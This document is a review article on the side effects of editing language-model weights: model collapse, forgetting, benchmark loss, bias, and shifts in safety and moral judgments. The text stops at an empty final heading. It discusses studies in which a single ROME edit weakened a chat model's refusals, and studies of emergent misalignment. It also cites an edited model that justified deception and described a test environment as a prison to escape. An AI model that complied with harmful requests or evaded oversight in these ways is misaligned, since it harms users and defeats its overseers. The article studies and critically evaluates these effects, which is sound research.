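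Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently reached the same diagnosis in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*. They measured the denominators in GPT-J and found an average of 0.04 for edits that broke the model and 12.78 for ordinary edits. When they used the averaged key everywhere, the highest perplexity among the edits that had broken the model fell from 25,909 to 52, almost the level of the unedited model.

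They also explain why common one-word subjects caused collapse. The first token of a prompt has no text before it, and in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J its key is very unlike the key of the same word later in a text. A prompt that begins "Minecraft" therefore has a bare key far from the averaged one. Llama 2, Mistral and Llama 3 avoid this because their software puts a special token before every prompt; without that token, they collapse too. Why the 21 names ending in a full stop broke Llama 2 remains unexplained.

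Correcting the code stops the collapse but doesn't make these edits work. Among the edits that used to break GPT-2 XL, only 5% succeeded after the correction, compared with over 90% normally, because a user's prompt still begins with the subject. Putting random text before the prompt, which a real user would not do, raised success to 100%, but only 17% of reworded prompts then produced the new answer.

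The coding mistake explains most of the collapses after a single ROME edit, but not the collapse with MEMIT. Models did not collapse when MEMIT made each of these edits alone, but they did when it edited the hard facts in sequence.

### Gradual and sudden forgetting

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, made long sequences of CounterFact edits to GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. They drew four random lists of 1,000 facts and tracked whether each new edit worked, whether earlier edits still worked, and how well the model did on four language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive.

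With ROME, nearly every new edit worked at first, while scores on neighbouring facts, earlier edits and the language tasks fell gradually. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit made the model lose almost everything at once, including the ability to be edited further. With MEMIT, tested on one longer list, the model lost about a third as many earlier edits as with ROME and broke down after roughly 1,400 edits.

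Gupta and colleagues suggest that the later layers are tuned to the edited layer's original output and can't use the layer's output once it has drifted too far. The evidence is that the distance from the original weights grew slowly and then jumped when the model collapsed.

Applying the final edit alone to the original model tested whether that edit or the accumulated changes caused the model to break. With ROME, the final edit broke the model immediately and moved the weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit. With MEMIT, the final edit alone did not break the model, so the earlier edits must have contributed.

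The same coding mistake therefore probably caused ROME's sudden phase. If 85 of CounterFact's 21,919 facts break GPT-J, a random list of 100 facts has about a 32% chance of containing at least one of them, and a list of 1,000 has about a 98% chance. This matches the number of edits at which the breakdowns occurred. With the corrected code, GPT-J went through 5,000 edits without a sudden collapse, although *Rebuilding ROME* reports that performance still declines after many edits.

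Smaller updates can slow the gradual phase. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) attribute the damage to updates that fit the new fact too closely. Their method, RECT, keeps only the entries of the update with the largest relative change and sets the rest to zero. In GPT-2 XL, removing more entries better preserved the model's abilities on most tasks, such as summarising and question answering. Keeping the 40% with the largest relative change preserved the edits better than keeping a random 40%, but keeping only 20% could weaken them. In the later tests by Liu and colleagues, RECT's benchmark scores still fell almost to zero after 2,000 edits.

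### Benchmarks after up to 1,000 edits

In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, the broadest of the early studies, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) edited base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, as well as GPT-2 XL and six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models. The table shows results, in percentages, for the base version of Llama 2 after sequential CounterFact edits. MMLU consists of exam questions, GSM8K of school maths problems, BBH of hard reasoning tasks and CommonsenseQA of everyday reasoning questions.

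| Method | Edits | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 45.9 | 14.4 | 40.0 | 59.2 |
| ROME | 20 | 44.2 | 14.9 | 38.2 | 56.3 |
| ROME | 50 | 27.0 | 4.2 | 28.4 | 20.3 |
| ROME | 100 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 50 | 45.7 | 15.1 | 39.3 | 59.1 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 44.3 | 9.9 | 37.7 | 53.7 |
| MEMIT | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PMET | 1,000 | 45.7 | 13.2 | 39.2 | 58.2 |
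| MEND | 1,000 | 45.7 | 16.0 | 39.8 | 58.6 |

The scores fall to zero rather than to chance because the broken models output nothing or random characters. Li and colleagues call this the "muting effect", and models edited with ROME, MEMIT or PMET all showed it after 10,000 edits. The paper concludes that most methods are safe for a few dozen edits at best.

That is a fair warning about the methods of the time, but several of the results need careful interpretation. MEND seems harmless here after 1,000 edits, whereas Yang and colleagues found that 107 ordinary MEND edits raised the same model's perplexity to about 45,000. They also found Llama 2 almost intact after 107 ordinary ROME edits, while in the table that many edits destroy it. The choice of facts may explain part of the difference for ROME. For MEND, the edits in one of the studies may have changed the weights very little, which we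 can't tell from benchmark scores alone.

The losses in the table differ widely between abilities, although the paper also says that editing harms all abilities about equally. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama 2 lost about 3% of its MMLU score and 32% of its GSM8K score. The difference was larger for Mistral. After ten PMET edits, its MMLU score had fallen only from 62.3% to 62.0%, but its CommonsenseQA score had fallen from 69.5% to 37.9%. After 20 edits, every score was zero.

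Li and colleagues report that larger models suffer fewer side effects, but the evidence is weak. After ten ROME edits, the Pythia model with 1 billion weights still scored 25% on MMLU, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion scored 2% and 3%. All six models started close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they had little measurable ability on MMLU to lose. The MEMIT results for the 2.8 and 6.9 billion models are identical to four decimal places in all 12 entries, which suggests a copying error.

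A similar problem affects the claim that chat models withstand editing better than base models. For ROME and PMET, the scores reported for the edited Llama 2 chat model are nearly the same as those for the edited base model, even where the unedited models differ, so the chat model's scores may actually have been measured on the base model. The MEMIT results are mixed. After 100 edits, Llama 2's chat version had kept more of its maths score than the base version, but Mistral's chat version had stopped answering while its base version still scored 25% on MMLU.

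Li and colleagues measured safety with TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods, and ToxiGen, which tests whether it can classify statements as hateful or not. The chat version of Mistral scored 39.2% on TruthfulQA before editing, 38.7% after 20 ROME edits and 26.4% after 50. After 50 edits, its MMLU score had also fallen from 53.5% to 41.2%, so the loss of truthfulness may be part of a general decline.

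The ToxiGen scores are even weaker evidence. Unedited Llama 2 scored 42.8%, worse than guessing, while many ruined models scored higher, at 56.67%, and others scored 43.33%. Those last two scores add up to 100%, as they would if one group of models gave the same answer to every statement and the other group always gave the opposite answer. Neither test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, so the paper's conclusion that a few dozen edits compromise safety goes further than its evidence.

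### What newer methods have achieved

*SCAN* compares methods on more recent models. The table gives its CounterFact results after 1,000 edits, applied in batches of 100 where the method allows batching. All values are percentages.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Qwen3 8B: reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 9.3 | 5.4 | 0.1 |
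| RECT | 10.4 | 8.1 | 0.4 | 42.6 | 27.8 | 2.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.7 | 39.6 | 45.9 | 91.9 | 25.9 | 74.5 |
| GRACE | 100 | 1.0 | 99.8 | 100 | 0.7 | 100.0 |
| SCAN | 100 | 86.7 | 95.1 | 100 | 98.3 | 93.0 |

AlphaEdit, which projects each update away from sampled keys, still learned nearly all its edits where MEMIT had collapsed. But it also changed more than half of the neighbouring answers on Llama, so it had side effects even without collapsing. The comparison with MEMIT is not quite fair, because the settings let MEMIT move a subject's internal state more than five times as far as AlphaEdit could.

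SCAN does not change the original weights. It uses a *transcoder*, an extra network that reproduces a feed-forward layer's output as a sum of a few active features.

1. For each edit, SCAN traces which features contributed to the old answer and keeps those active at the subject's last token.
2. It trains new output vectors for these features so that the model gives the new answer.
3. When a prompt arrives, it compares the prompt's features with those stored for each edit. If they overlap enough, it adds the difference between the new and old vectors to the model's internal state.

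Liu and colleagues report that editing with SCAN preserved scores on six benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, through 3,000 edits, whereas scores with MEMIT and RECT were near zero after 2,000.

This is good news for anyone who needs thousands of corrections, but a flat curve means something different for SCAN than for a weight edit. If no stored edit matches a maths problem, the edited model behaves exactly like the original, so its score can't change. The risk is that the wrong prompt will trigger an edit. In a check on 1,000 CounterFact facts with Qwen3 8B, the overlap rule wrongly matched about 7% of neighbouring prompts to the edit. Such errors would hardly affect scores on benchmarks unrelated to the edited facts.

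### Are the tests broad enough?

Five of the six benchmarks in *SCAN* are multiple-choice tests of knowledge or everyday reasoning, and the sixth is school maths. None covers long passages, code, conversations, other languages or the refusal of harmful requests. A result of "no degradation" on these benchmarks is therefore evidence only about answering exam-style questions. The lack of long passages matters especially, because the models edited by Rosati and colleagues drifted from the facts in long passages in ways that short answers did not predict.

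Some abilities can also fail sooner than others. Gupta and colleagues found that MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL destroyed its ability to recognise paraphrases long before the general collapse. This result and the maths and CommonsenseQA losses above mean that a high score on one benchmark is poor evidence that an edited model still does well on another.

The number of questions also limits the claim. Gupta and colleagues used 200 examples per task to save time. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the 95% margin of error on 200 questions is about 5.5 points either way, so a loss of a few points could easily go unnoticed. Even on a large benchmark, the average score can stay level while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

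### Reading the curve and choosing where to stop

A graph of ability against the number of edits is useful only with reference lines for the unedited model's score, including its margin of error, and for the score of a broken model. A broken model scores at chance when the tester compares the probabilities of fixed options, and zero when the model must write its answer. The graph should also show edit success, because a flat line means little if the edits failed, as they mostly did with MEMIT on the hard facts.

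The results for MEMIT on Llama 2 show how to limit the number of edits. Suppose a team will accept a loss of two points on any benchmark. After 100 edits, MMLU fell by 1.6 points, which would be acceptable on its own. But GSM8K fell by 4.5 points, well outside the margin of error for its 1,319 questions. The team should therefore stop at 50 edits, the last point tested where every score was within the limit, or run more tests between 50 and 100.

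The curve depends on the list of facts. ROME's breaking point varied from about 100 to 1,000 edits between random lists, so a tester should try several lists and orders and use the earliest breaking point. If a curve drops suddenly, the tester can apply the last edit before the drop to the original model on its own. If that edit alone causes the damage, the tester should leave out that fact; otherwise, the tester should allow fewer edits overall.

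Running full benchmarks after every edit is rarely practical. A full run of MMLU on Llama 2 took Li and colleagues 103 minutes with software built for speed, and 840 minutes without it. Perplexity on a fixed set of sentences can be checked between full runs, but the threshold for concern should be much lower than 1,000. Llama 2 had lost nearly all its ability on Natural Questions by the time its perplexity reached 100, so a rise of even a few per cent is a reason to run the full benchmarks before making another edit.

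## Can editing facts alter a model's safety, bias or stated values?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and avoid prejudiced answers. This behaviour depends on the same weights as the model's factual knowledge, so an edit that makes a model say the Louvre is in Rome could in principle also make it more willing to explain how to build a bomb. Researchers have measured large changes of this kind after edits with harmful content, but the changes they have found after ordinary factual edits are mostly small or hard to tell apart from other damage to the model.

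### Telling a change in safety from general damage

If an edited model gives more unsafe answers, the content of the edit is only one possible cause. The rate may have risen by chance, because a model that picks its words at random answers a little differently on every run. The edit may have damaged the model in general, as probably happened to the Mistral chat model that Li and colleagues edited, whose truthfulness and exam scores fell together. Or any change of that size to that layer might weaken refusals, whatever fact it edits.

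Repeating the test on the unedited model shows how much the rate varies by chance, and general benchmarks can reveal broad damage. A control edit helps separate the effect of an edit's subject from the effect of changing the weights at all. It uses the same method and layer and changes the weights by the same amount, but its content is neutral. Suppose a chat model complies with 10% of harmful requests before editing, 16% after an edit about explosives and 15% after an equally large edit about the Louvre. The explosives edit raised the rate by six points, but the Louvre edit raised it by five, so only one point depends on the subject.

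The main results in the studies below come from comparing an edited model with the unedited one. This comparison can show that behaviour changed, but not how much of the change depends on what the edit was about.

### Planting a harmful answer

*Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind* (Hazra, Layek and colleagues, 2024) tested whether one edit can break a chat model's safeguards. It used six topics from NicheHazardQA, a set of 500 unethical questions the team built.

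1. They had Mistral 7B, which they treat as an unsafe model, write questions on each topic, and kept those that a safer model raised ethical concerns about.
2. They had the unsafe model answer these questions, and kept the answers that ChatGPT also judged unethical.
3. They picked one question from a topic and used ROME to insert its unethical answer into Llama 2 7B chat.
4. They asked the edited model the remaining questions on that topic and 150 questions on the other topics, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer was unethical.

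The table shows the percentage of unethical answers before and after a single edit.

| Topic of the edit | Same topic: before | Same topic: after | Other topics: before | Other topics: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech and discrimination | 24.6 | 53.4 | 35.4 | 38.1 |
| Fake news and propaganda | 30.1 | 66.0 | 30.4 | 34.5 |
| Cruelty and violence | 30.7 | 52.5 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and paranoia | 19.5 | 67.3 | 38.7 | 37.3 |
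| Controlling learners' thoughts and emotions | 30.7 | 38.4 | 24.3 | 29.1 |
| Advanced technology for weapons | 35.3 | 74.3 | 26.4 | 28.5 |
| Average | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.4 | 33.8 |

The edits doubled the rate of unethical answers on the same topic and hardly changed it on other topics. The model's score on the MMLU exam questions stayed within 0.3 points of its original 46.9%, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the increase.

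The experiment shows that a model edited to comply with one harmful request will comply with similar ones. This is far from showing that correcting a fact about a museum would make a model less safe. The abstract describes the result as a paradox in which adding accurate information makes a model less safe, but the "accurate information" is an answer to a question such as how to destroy cities with nuclear weapons.

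ROME's use of the subject's key probably explains much of the spread within a topic. One edit takes its subject, "hate speech and discrimination", from a question about using poetry to promote them. A test question about using political philosophy to promote hate speech and discrimination contains the same phrase, which would produce a similar key, so the edit would affect both questions. If so, the change is closer to generalisation than to a side effect.

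Hazra and colleagues also emphasise how many answers turned from ethical to unethical. On the other topics, 14.1% did on average. But it follows from the paper's figures that 11.8% changed in the opposite direction, which its discussion doesn't mention. Because these changes nearly cancel out, they look more like random variation in the answers or in GPT-4's judgments than like weakened safeguards.

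The large effect on the same topic is also specific to one combination of model and method. In the other combinations, the average rate of unethical answers rose much less:

- Llama 2 7B chat, edited with MEMIT: from 28.0% to 35.0%
- Gemma 7B, edited with ROME: from 16.2% to 24.2%
- Mistral 7B Instruct, edited with ROME: from 30.0% to 32.8%

Some individual topics changed much more than these averages. Gemma's rate on weapons questions fell from 37.3% to 8.5%, and Mistral's on fake news fell from 47.2% to 23.5%. But each topic has only 41 to 83 questions, and scores can differ even without an edit. For conspiracy theories, the paper gives unedited Llama 2 7B chat a rate of 19.5% in one table and 33.3% in another. Whether that gap comes from chance or from a different selection of questions, a ten-point change on a single topic is weak evidence that an edit had an effect.

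On HarmfulQA, an existing set of harmful questions on broader topics such as history and medicine, the average rate rose from 21.7% to 24.8% for questions on the same topic as the edit, and from 21.9% to 22.2% for those on other topics. This is close to a null result, even though the edits were again harmful.

*Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) reports that harmful answers written as pseudocode also rose sharply after ROME edits to Llama 2 7B, from 18.9% to 56.7% of responses. Editing higher layers generally lowered the rate for biotechnology and social media but raised it for cyber security and finance, so the edits did not simply switch off a single safeguard. This result is evidence about factual edits only to the extent that the edited content was harmless.

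General benchmarks can miss changes in a model's safety or bias. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* that editing one stereotyped statement into Llama 3 8B could make its answers more biased even about unrelated groups, while its scores on four general benchmarks moved by less than a point. Stable MMLU scores therefore help rule out general damage, but they are not evidence that a model is as safe or fair as before.

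### Editing a moral judgment

Edits can also target what a model says about right and wrong. For *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) wrote more than 1,200 such edits with the help of GPT-4, drawing on four ethical theories. Each edit replaces a common judgment of an action with an unusual one. For example, after one edit the model should say that cheating on an exam illustrates creativity rather than dishonesty.

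Most of the tests used GPT-2 XL, an old model without chat training. The table gives average scores (1 is perfect) for ROME and for LoRA fine-tuning.

| Prompt | ROME | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| The edited sentence | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same action with a different verb phrase | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The same action in different words | 0.27 | 0.86 |

After a ROME edit, the model gave the new judgment for "cheating on an exam" but usually not for a description such as "bending the rules during an exam". The model had learned only to complete a certain phrase with a certain word, which is much less than a change in values. Ripa and Davies suggest that this is because ROME treats the action as the subject of the edit, and a reworded prompt doesn't contain that subject.

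For neighbouring actions, the probability of the tested judgment changed by an average of only 0.0004 with ROME and 0.0009 with LoRA. These small changes are less reassuring than they seem, because a word that was improbable before the edit can't lose much probability. If an unedited model gives "irresponsibility" a probability of 0.001, reducing that to zero changes the score by only 0.001. Ripa and Davies call their locality test limited.

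Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*. They edited open chat models with about 7 to 8 billion weights, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. Each edit changed either what the model would do in one moral scenario or how it judged one action. They measured *moral accuracy*, the share of other scenarios in which the model's answer matched the accepted one. They report that a single edit could shift moral accuracy across many scenarios, and that ROME and a form of fine-tuning generally shifted it more than an instruction in the prompt did.

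The two studies don't directly contradict each other, since they used different models and measures. Moral accuracy can also fall without any change in what a model treats as right or wrong. Huang and colleagues balanced their scenarios between acceptable and unacceptable actions, so a model that an edit taught to reply "not wrong" to every question would be right about half the time, as would one that always replied "wrong". A neutral edit with an answer in the same format would show how much of the shift comes from such a habit. Huang and colleagues also note in their limitations section that they tested only text, so it remains open whether an edited agent would act differently in a more complex environment.

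### Editing facts about people

The most relevant evidence on ordinary edits comes from Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024), in *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*. Their dataset, Seesaw-CF, contains 3,516 edits to a person's gender, field of work, native language, citizenship or place of birth. They edited GPT-J with constrained fine-tuning, MEND and MEMIT, and the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B with MEMIT alone.

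One test measures whether editing a fact about one person changes what the model predicts about others. If an edit changes someone's native language from Dutch to English, the test prompts are about people who really are native English speakers, such as Barack Obama. The model's confidence in the right answer is measured as p(English) − p(Dutch), and the score is the change in that difference after the edit. A negative score means the model has become less confident in the right answer. Halevy and colleagues average the scores by race, region and gender to see whether confidence falls more for some groups than others.

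These are the results for citizenship edits to GPT-J:

| Origin of the people in the test | Fine-tuning | MEND | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Western Europe | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| Eastern Europe | −0.02 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| Middle East | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Africa | 0.01 | −0.20 | 0.11 |
| East Asia | −0.09 | −0.28 | 0.09 |

MEND made the model much less confident about the citizenship of African and East Asian people, while the model's confidence about North Americans hardly changed. MEMIT's effect is less clear, because another table in the paper gives the MEMIT values for Africa and East Asia with minus signs.

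Other edits affected different groups most. When fine-tuning changed places of birth, the model's confidence fell by 0.13 about Western Europeans and 0.11 about North Americans, but by only 0.05 about Africans and East Asians. So the abstract's statement that models become less confident about Asian and African subjects holds for some methods and facts, but not in general.

The test also misses leakage towards the *new* answer. Unlike CounterFact, Seesaw-CF uses questions about people who already share that answer, so this leakage raises their scores. After gender edits with MEND, confidence rose by about 0.9 in every racial group. This rise counts as harmless under the measure, but the same rise would appear if the edited model gave almost everyone the new gender.

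In the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, most of the changes in confidence after MEMIT edits were smaller than 0.01. The paper reports that confidence fell in a third of the comparisons by race for Mistral's chat version. That count includes a drop of about 0.0005, which few users could notice.

A second test measures whether editing one fact about a person makes the model less accurate on other facts about that person. The table shows the change in accuracy after MEMIT edits, where −0.32 is a drop of 32 percentage points.

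| Edited fact → tested fact | GPT-J | Llama 2 | Llama 2 chat | Mistral | Mistral chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender → field of work | −0.17 | −0.32 | −0.06 | −0.31 | −0.33 |
| Place of birth → field of work | −0.10 | −0.38 | −0.02 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| Field of work → citizenship | −0.08 | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.21 |
| Place of birth → gender | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average of all eight pairs | −0.05 | −0.17 | −0.01 | −0.17 | −0.16 |

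Halevy and colleagues see strong gender and nationality biases in these results. However, locate-and-edit methods tend to damage other facts about the edited subject regardless of what the edit changes. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the new, wrong answers follow a stereotype. There would be evidence of gender bias if editing a woman's gender changed her field from physics to the arts more often than an equally large edit to, say, her date of birth.

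Llama 2 chat's scores barely fell. It may be more robust, or it may have answered few of these questions correctly before editing. Mistral's chat version lost about as much as its base version, so chat training doesn't reliably protect this kind of knowledge. None of these scores measures whether the chat models still refuse harmful requests.

The clearest sign of bias appears in longer text. Three annotators compared 252 pairs of descriptions that GPT-J wrote before and after MEMIT edits. They scored flaws such as sexism and xenophobia as 1 if the flaw was more present after the edit, −1 if it was more present before and 0 if there was no difference. After gender edits, the average score for sexism was 0.51. After citizenship edits, the averages were 0.17 for xenophobia, 0.08 for unprompted religious content and 0.06 for racism. Edits to a person's field of work caused no significant increase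 in any flaw. These edits serve as a partial control because they differed from the others only in the kind of fact changed.

But the edits may have revealed a bias that was already there. Most of the gender edits turned men into women, and if GPT-J already writes sexist descriptions of women, a successful edit will produce one. Comparing the edited descriptions with the unedited model's descriptions of real women would show whether the edits introduced the bias or revealed it. Some of the text is also incoherent. One edited description began by calling the physicist Arthur Schawlow "a female cat". After an edit changed the mathematician Michel Chasles's citizenship from French to stateless, the model wrote that he "is a legal concept that emerged in the wake of the Holocaust". Both sentences suggest harmful associations, but they also suggest that the edited model no longer correctly identifies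 the person it is describing.

### Why narrow fine-tuning can spread further

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can change its answers on quite different subjects, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. As *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts, Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code could also give harmful answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society. Later work found the same effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports recommendations.

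These models differ from a factually edited model mainly in that they learned from many examples with a common pattern, whereas a single factual edit changes one association. The size of the weight change may matter less, since researchers have produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-one LoRA adapter, and a ROME edit also has rank one. But ROME ties its change to one subject's key, while fine-tuning adjusts the change until it responds to something that all the examples share. If that shared feature is as general as a question that calls for advice, the change can affect a very wide range of prompts.

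By this reasoning, correcting one date should not cause emergent misalignment, but a long run of similar edits might. Researchers apply thousands of CounterFact edits in sequence, all of which plant falsehoods, so these edits resemble a narrow training set of wrong answers more closely than a series of real corrections would. A fair test would compare a sequence of false edits with a sequence of real corrections, with the same number of edits and total change to the weights, on questions unrelated to the edited facts.

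The choice of questions would matter, because a model with emergent misalignment can still refuse direct requests for harmful help, and a test of refusals alone could miss the misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the misalignment was broad but affected some questions much more than others. A tester who asks only a few questions about values could therefore easily choose ones whose answers stay the same. The model's internal states on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning helped to predict the later scores.

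## How can changes be found that nobody thought to test for?

A benchmark can detect a change only if someone has chosen to measure it. A tester who has edited a model to say that the Louvre is in Rome may check facts about nearby museums, exam scores and refusals, and still miss that the model now writes about actors as if they were political prisoners. In one experiment, ten edits made with the ROME method had almost exactly that effect. To find such changes, researchers compare large samples of free text from the original and edited models, give both models inputs that no written prompt could produce, or compare the models' weights and internal states.

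### Letting a language model propose the differences

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that starts without a list of things to measure.

1. Sort a large collection of prompts into contexts, each covering one topic.
2. Have the unedited and the edited model answer the same prompts in free text of up to 112 tokens.
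3. For each context, show GPT-5 twenty answers from each model and have it write a hypothesis about how they differ.
4. Give a second language model, the judge, this hypothesis and a single answer to a prompt that GPT-5 did not see. Without knowing which model wrote the answer, the judge rates from 0 to 100 how well it fits the description of the unedited model. Repeat this for many answers.
5. Keep the hypothesis if the ratings separate the two models better than chance.
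6. Have GPT-5 summarise the surviving hypotheses as a list of themes.

The prompts came from three collections. Persona has 135 categories of statements that a certain kind of person might make, and each prompt asks whether the model would say one of them. BOLD has 23,679 openings of Wikipedia sentences for the model to finish, and Pope and colleagues sorted these into 50 contexts. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, grouped into 15 contexts.

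Step 5 uses AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the judge rates a random answer from the unedited model higher than a random answer from the edited one. Suppose the judge rates three answers from the unedited model 90, 70 and 40, and two from the edited model 60 and 20. The unedited model's answer is rated higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect one scores 1.

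A tester who checks 135 hypotheses at the usual 5% level should expect about seven to pass by chance even if the models are identical. Pope and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most 0.05 · i/M, and accepts the first i hypotheses. If only one of the 135 hypotheses passes, its p-value must be below about 0.0004, but if 41 pass, the largest of their p-values can be about 0.015. On average, at most about 5% of the accepted hypotheses should be false positives.

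### Can it find a change that someone planted?

To test the procedure on known differences, Pope and colleagues compared a Gemini model with a copy whose prompt told it to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a Hindu or someone who wants power. They tested 36 such personas, four times each, and searched for each one using prompts about the other 35. In every run, at least one hypothesis described the persona, and on average 65% of the contexts led to such a hypothesis. A language model judged whether each hypothesis matched the persona, and it agreed with two human raters about as often as they agreed with each other.

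Some personas were much harder to recover. The one opposed to LGBTQ rights turned up in only 10% of contexts, probably because the model tended to avoid playing it. Supporters of gun rights turned up in 46%, since most prompts have nothing to do with guns.

This is good evidence that the procedure finds changes that affect most of a model's answers. The AUC averaged 0.94, so the judge could usually distinguish the models after reading a few sentences. An unwanted effect of a weight edit may be far weaker or appear in only one answer in a hundred. Planting a persona in a small share of the answers would be a closer test of whether the procedure can find such an effect.

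### What ten ROME edits did to Llama 3

Pope and colleagues then used ROME to make ten edits in sequence to the base version of Llama 3 8B, with questions and answers based on zsRE. One edit was meant to make the model answer that Abel Seyler lived in Tirana, the capital of Albania, when he died, and another that Mohammad Naseem lived in Tajikistan when he died. The edits worked by the usual measures, with reliability and generalisation both at 98%.

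The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three runs, with the average AUC of those that passed in brackets. For comparison, it includes a Llama 2 7B model that other researchers fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter, and a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

| Change to the model | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
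| Ten ROME edits | 41 (0.63) | 37 (0.71) | 13 (0.71) |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 (0.59) | 0.7 (0.58) |
| Training on reasoning | 108 (0.74) | 25 (0.70) | 13 (0.71) |

On BOLD, ten edits produced more confirmed differences than retraining the model to reason. This may be partly because the judge rated 200 answers per hypothesis for the edits and 120 for the reasoning model, and more ratings make a weak difference easier to confirm.

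The clearest theme was a drift towards Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, whatever the prompt was about. In one BOLD context (AUC 0.88), the unedited model mostly described the subjects as entertainers and listed their films, while the edited model described them as exiles, prisoners and victims of assassination, often with links to Albania or the USSR. The edited model also tended to answer open questions with questionnaires, diagnostic labels and multiple-choice items. Pope and colleagues suspect that this comes from the question format of the edits.

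The drift goes further than the "loud facts" in the Louvre experiment, where Rome wrongly appeared in the output after a mention of the museum. Here, the BOLD prompts about entertainers had nothing to do with Seyler or Naseem. Leakage between keys could explain the drift, since one of these edits would push every affected subject towards Tirana.

The usual Persona test missed all of this. It compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the model's next token, and these shifted by only 0.015 on average across the 135 categories. The two models agreed with nearly the same statements, but the text they wrote after answering differed.

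The third theme is the most worrying and has the weakest support. Pope and colleagues report an "ethical drift" in which the edited model more often endorsed maximising utility and gaining dominance, and was readier to justify harm or deception. For example, it described a test environment as a prison to escape from, while the unedited model discussed it as a safety tool. The paper tabulates three examples, with AUCs of 0.58 to 0.60 in the categories where GPT-5 proposed them and 0.49 to 0.56 in other categories. The test environment example had the AUC of 0.49, which is no better than chance.

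The hypotheses also combine several differences. One is that the edited model treats deception as a means to good ends and brings in religious and psychological language. A judge could pick out the edited model from the religious language alone, and the whole hypothesis would pass. GPT-5 then wrote the themes from such hypotheses, and no statistical test checked those themes. Concluding that correcting facts makes a model less ethical would require a direct test of honesty or harmfulness, with the control edits described in the previous section.

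### How much is an AUC of 0.6 or 0.7?

The judge can tell very little from a single answer about which model wrote it. Across all the hypotheses about the edited model, including the failed ones, the AUC averaged 0.63. This means that when the judge sees one answer from each model, it ranks them correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When it saw only one answer, it named the right model 60% of the time.

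But a low AUC can hide a serious fault. Suppose an edit ruins one answer in five so badly that the judge always recognises it, and leaves the other four indistinguishable from the original model's. The AUC is then

0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.6

A slight change of tone in every answer could also give 0.6. The first edited model is unusable and the second is probably fine, so a tester has to read the answers that the judge rated most typical of the edited model.

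The number of confirmed hypotheses is an even poorer guide to the size of a side effect, because many hypotheses describe the same drift in different contexts. The count for Persona also varied by about 12 between runs. With the main judge, an average of 29 hypotheses per prompt collection passed for the edited model, compared with 14 with a Gemini judge and 17 with GPT-5 nano. The results from all three judges still showed that the edits changed the model more than the Harry Potter training did and less than the reasoning training did.

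### The model that forgot Harry Potter

On Persona, none of the 135 hypotheses passed in any of the three runs, although the judge rated 400 answers per hypothesis, twice as many as for the ROME edits. A procedure prone to false alarms should have produced some here, so the result is reassuring, though comparing a model with itself would be a cleaner check.

A fixed benchmark detected a change that the procedure missed. The forgetful model's agreement with utilitarian statements fell by 0.089 on the yes/no test, about six times the average shift after the ROME edits, but the procedure's matching hypothesis failed. Pope and colleagues recommend their procedure as a complement to benchmarks, and this case supports using both.

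Ten hypotheses passed on BOLD, and they describe a model that leaves blanks, gives vague answers and gets people's roles wrong. None mentions Harry Potter. Pope and colleagues think suppressing one set of names made the model worse at completing sentences about people and things in general. The effect was mild, with no AUC above 0.644. A tester who had used only the Persona prompts would have reported no side effects.

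That dependence on the prompts is the main limit Pope and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that the procedure is based on typical answers, so it can miss rare failures and those that only an attacker would provoke. They add that the judge is noisy and that its verdicts depend on the model used. At about ten cents per hypothesis, checking 200 hypotheses about an edited model costs about $20 in fees, plus the cost of generating tens of thousands of answers. This is affordable for a final audit, but too slow to repeat after every edit.

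### Had the edits simply damaged the model?

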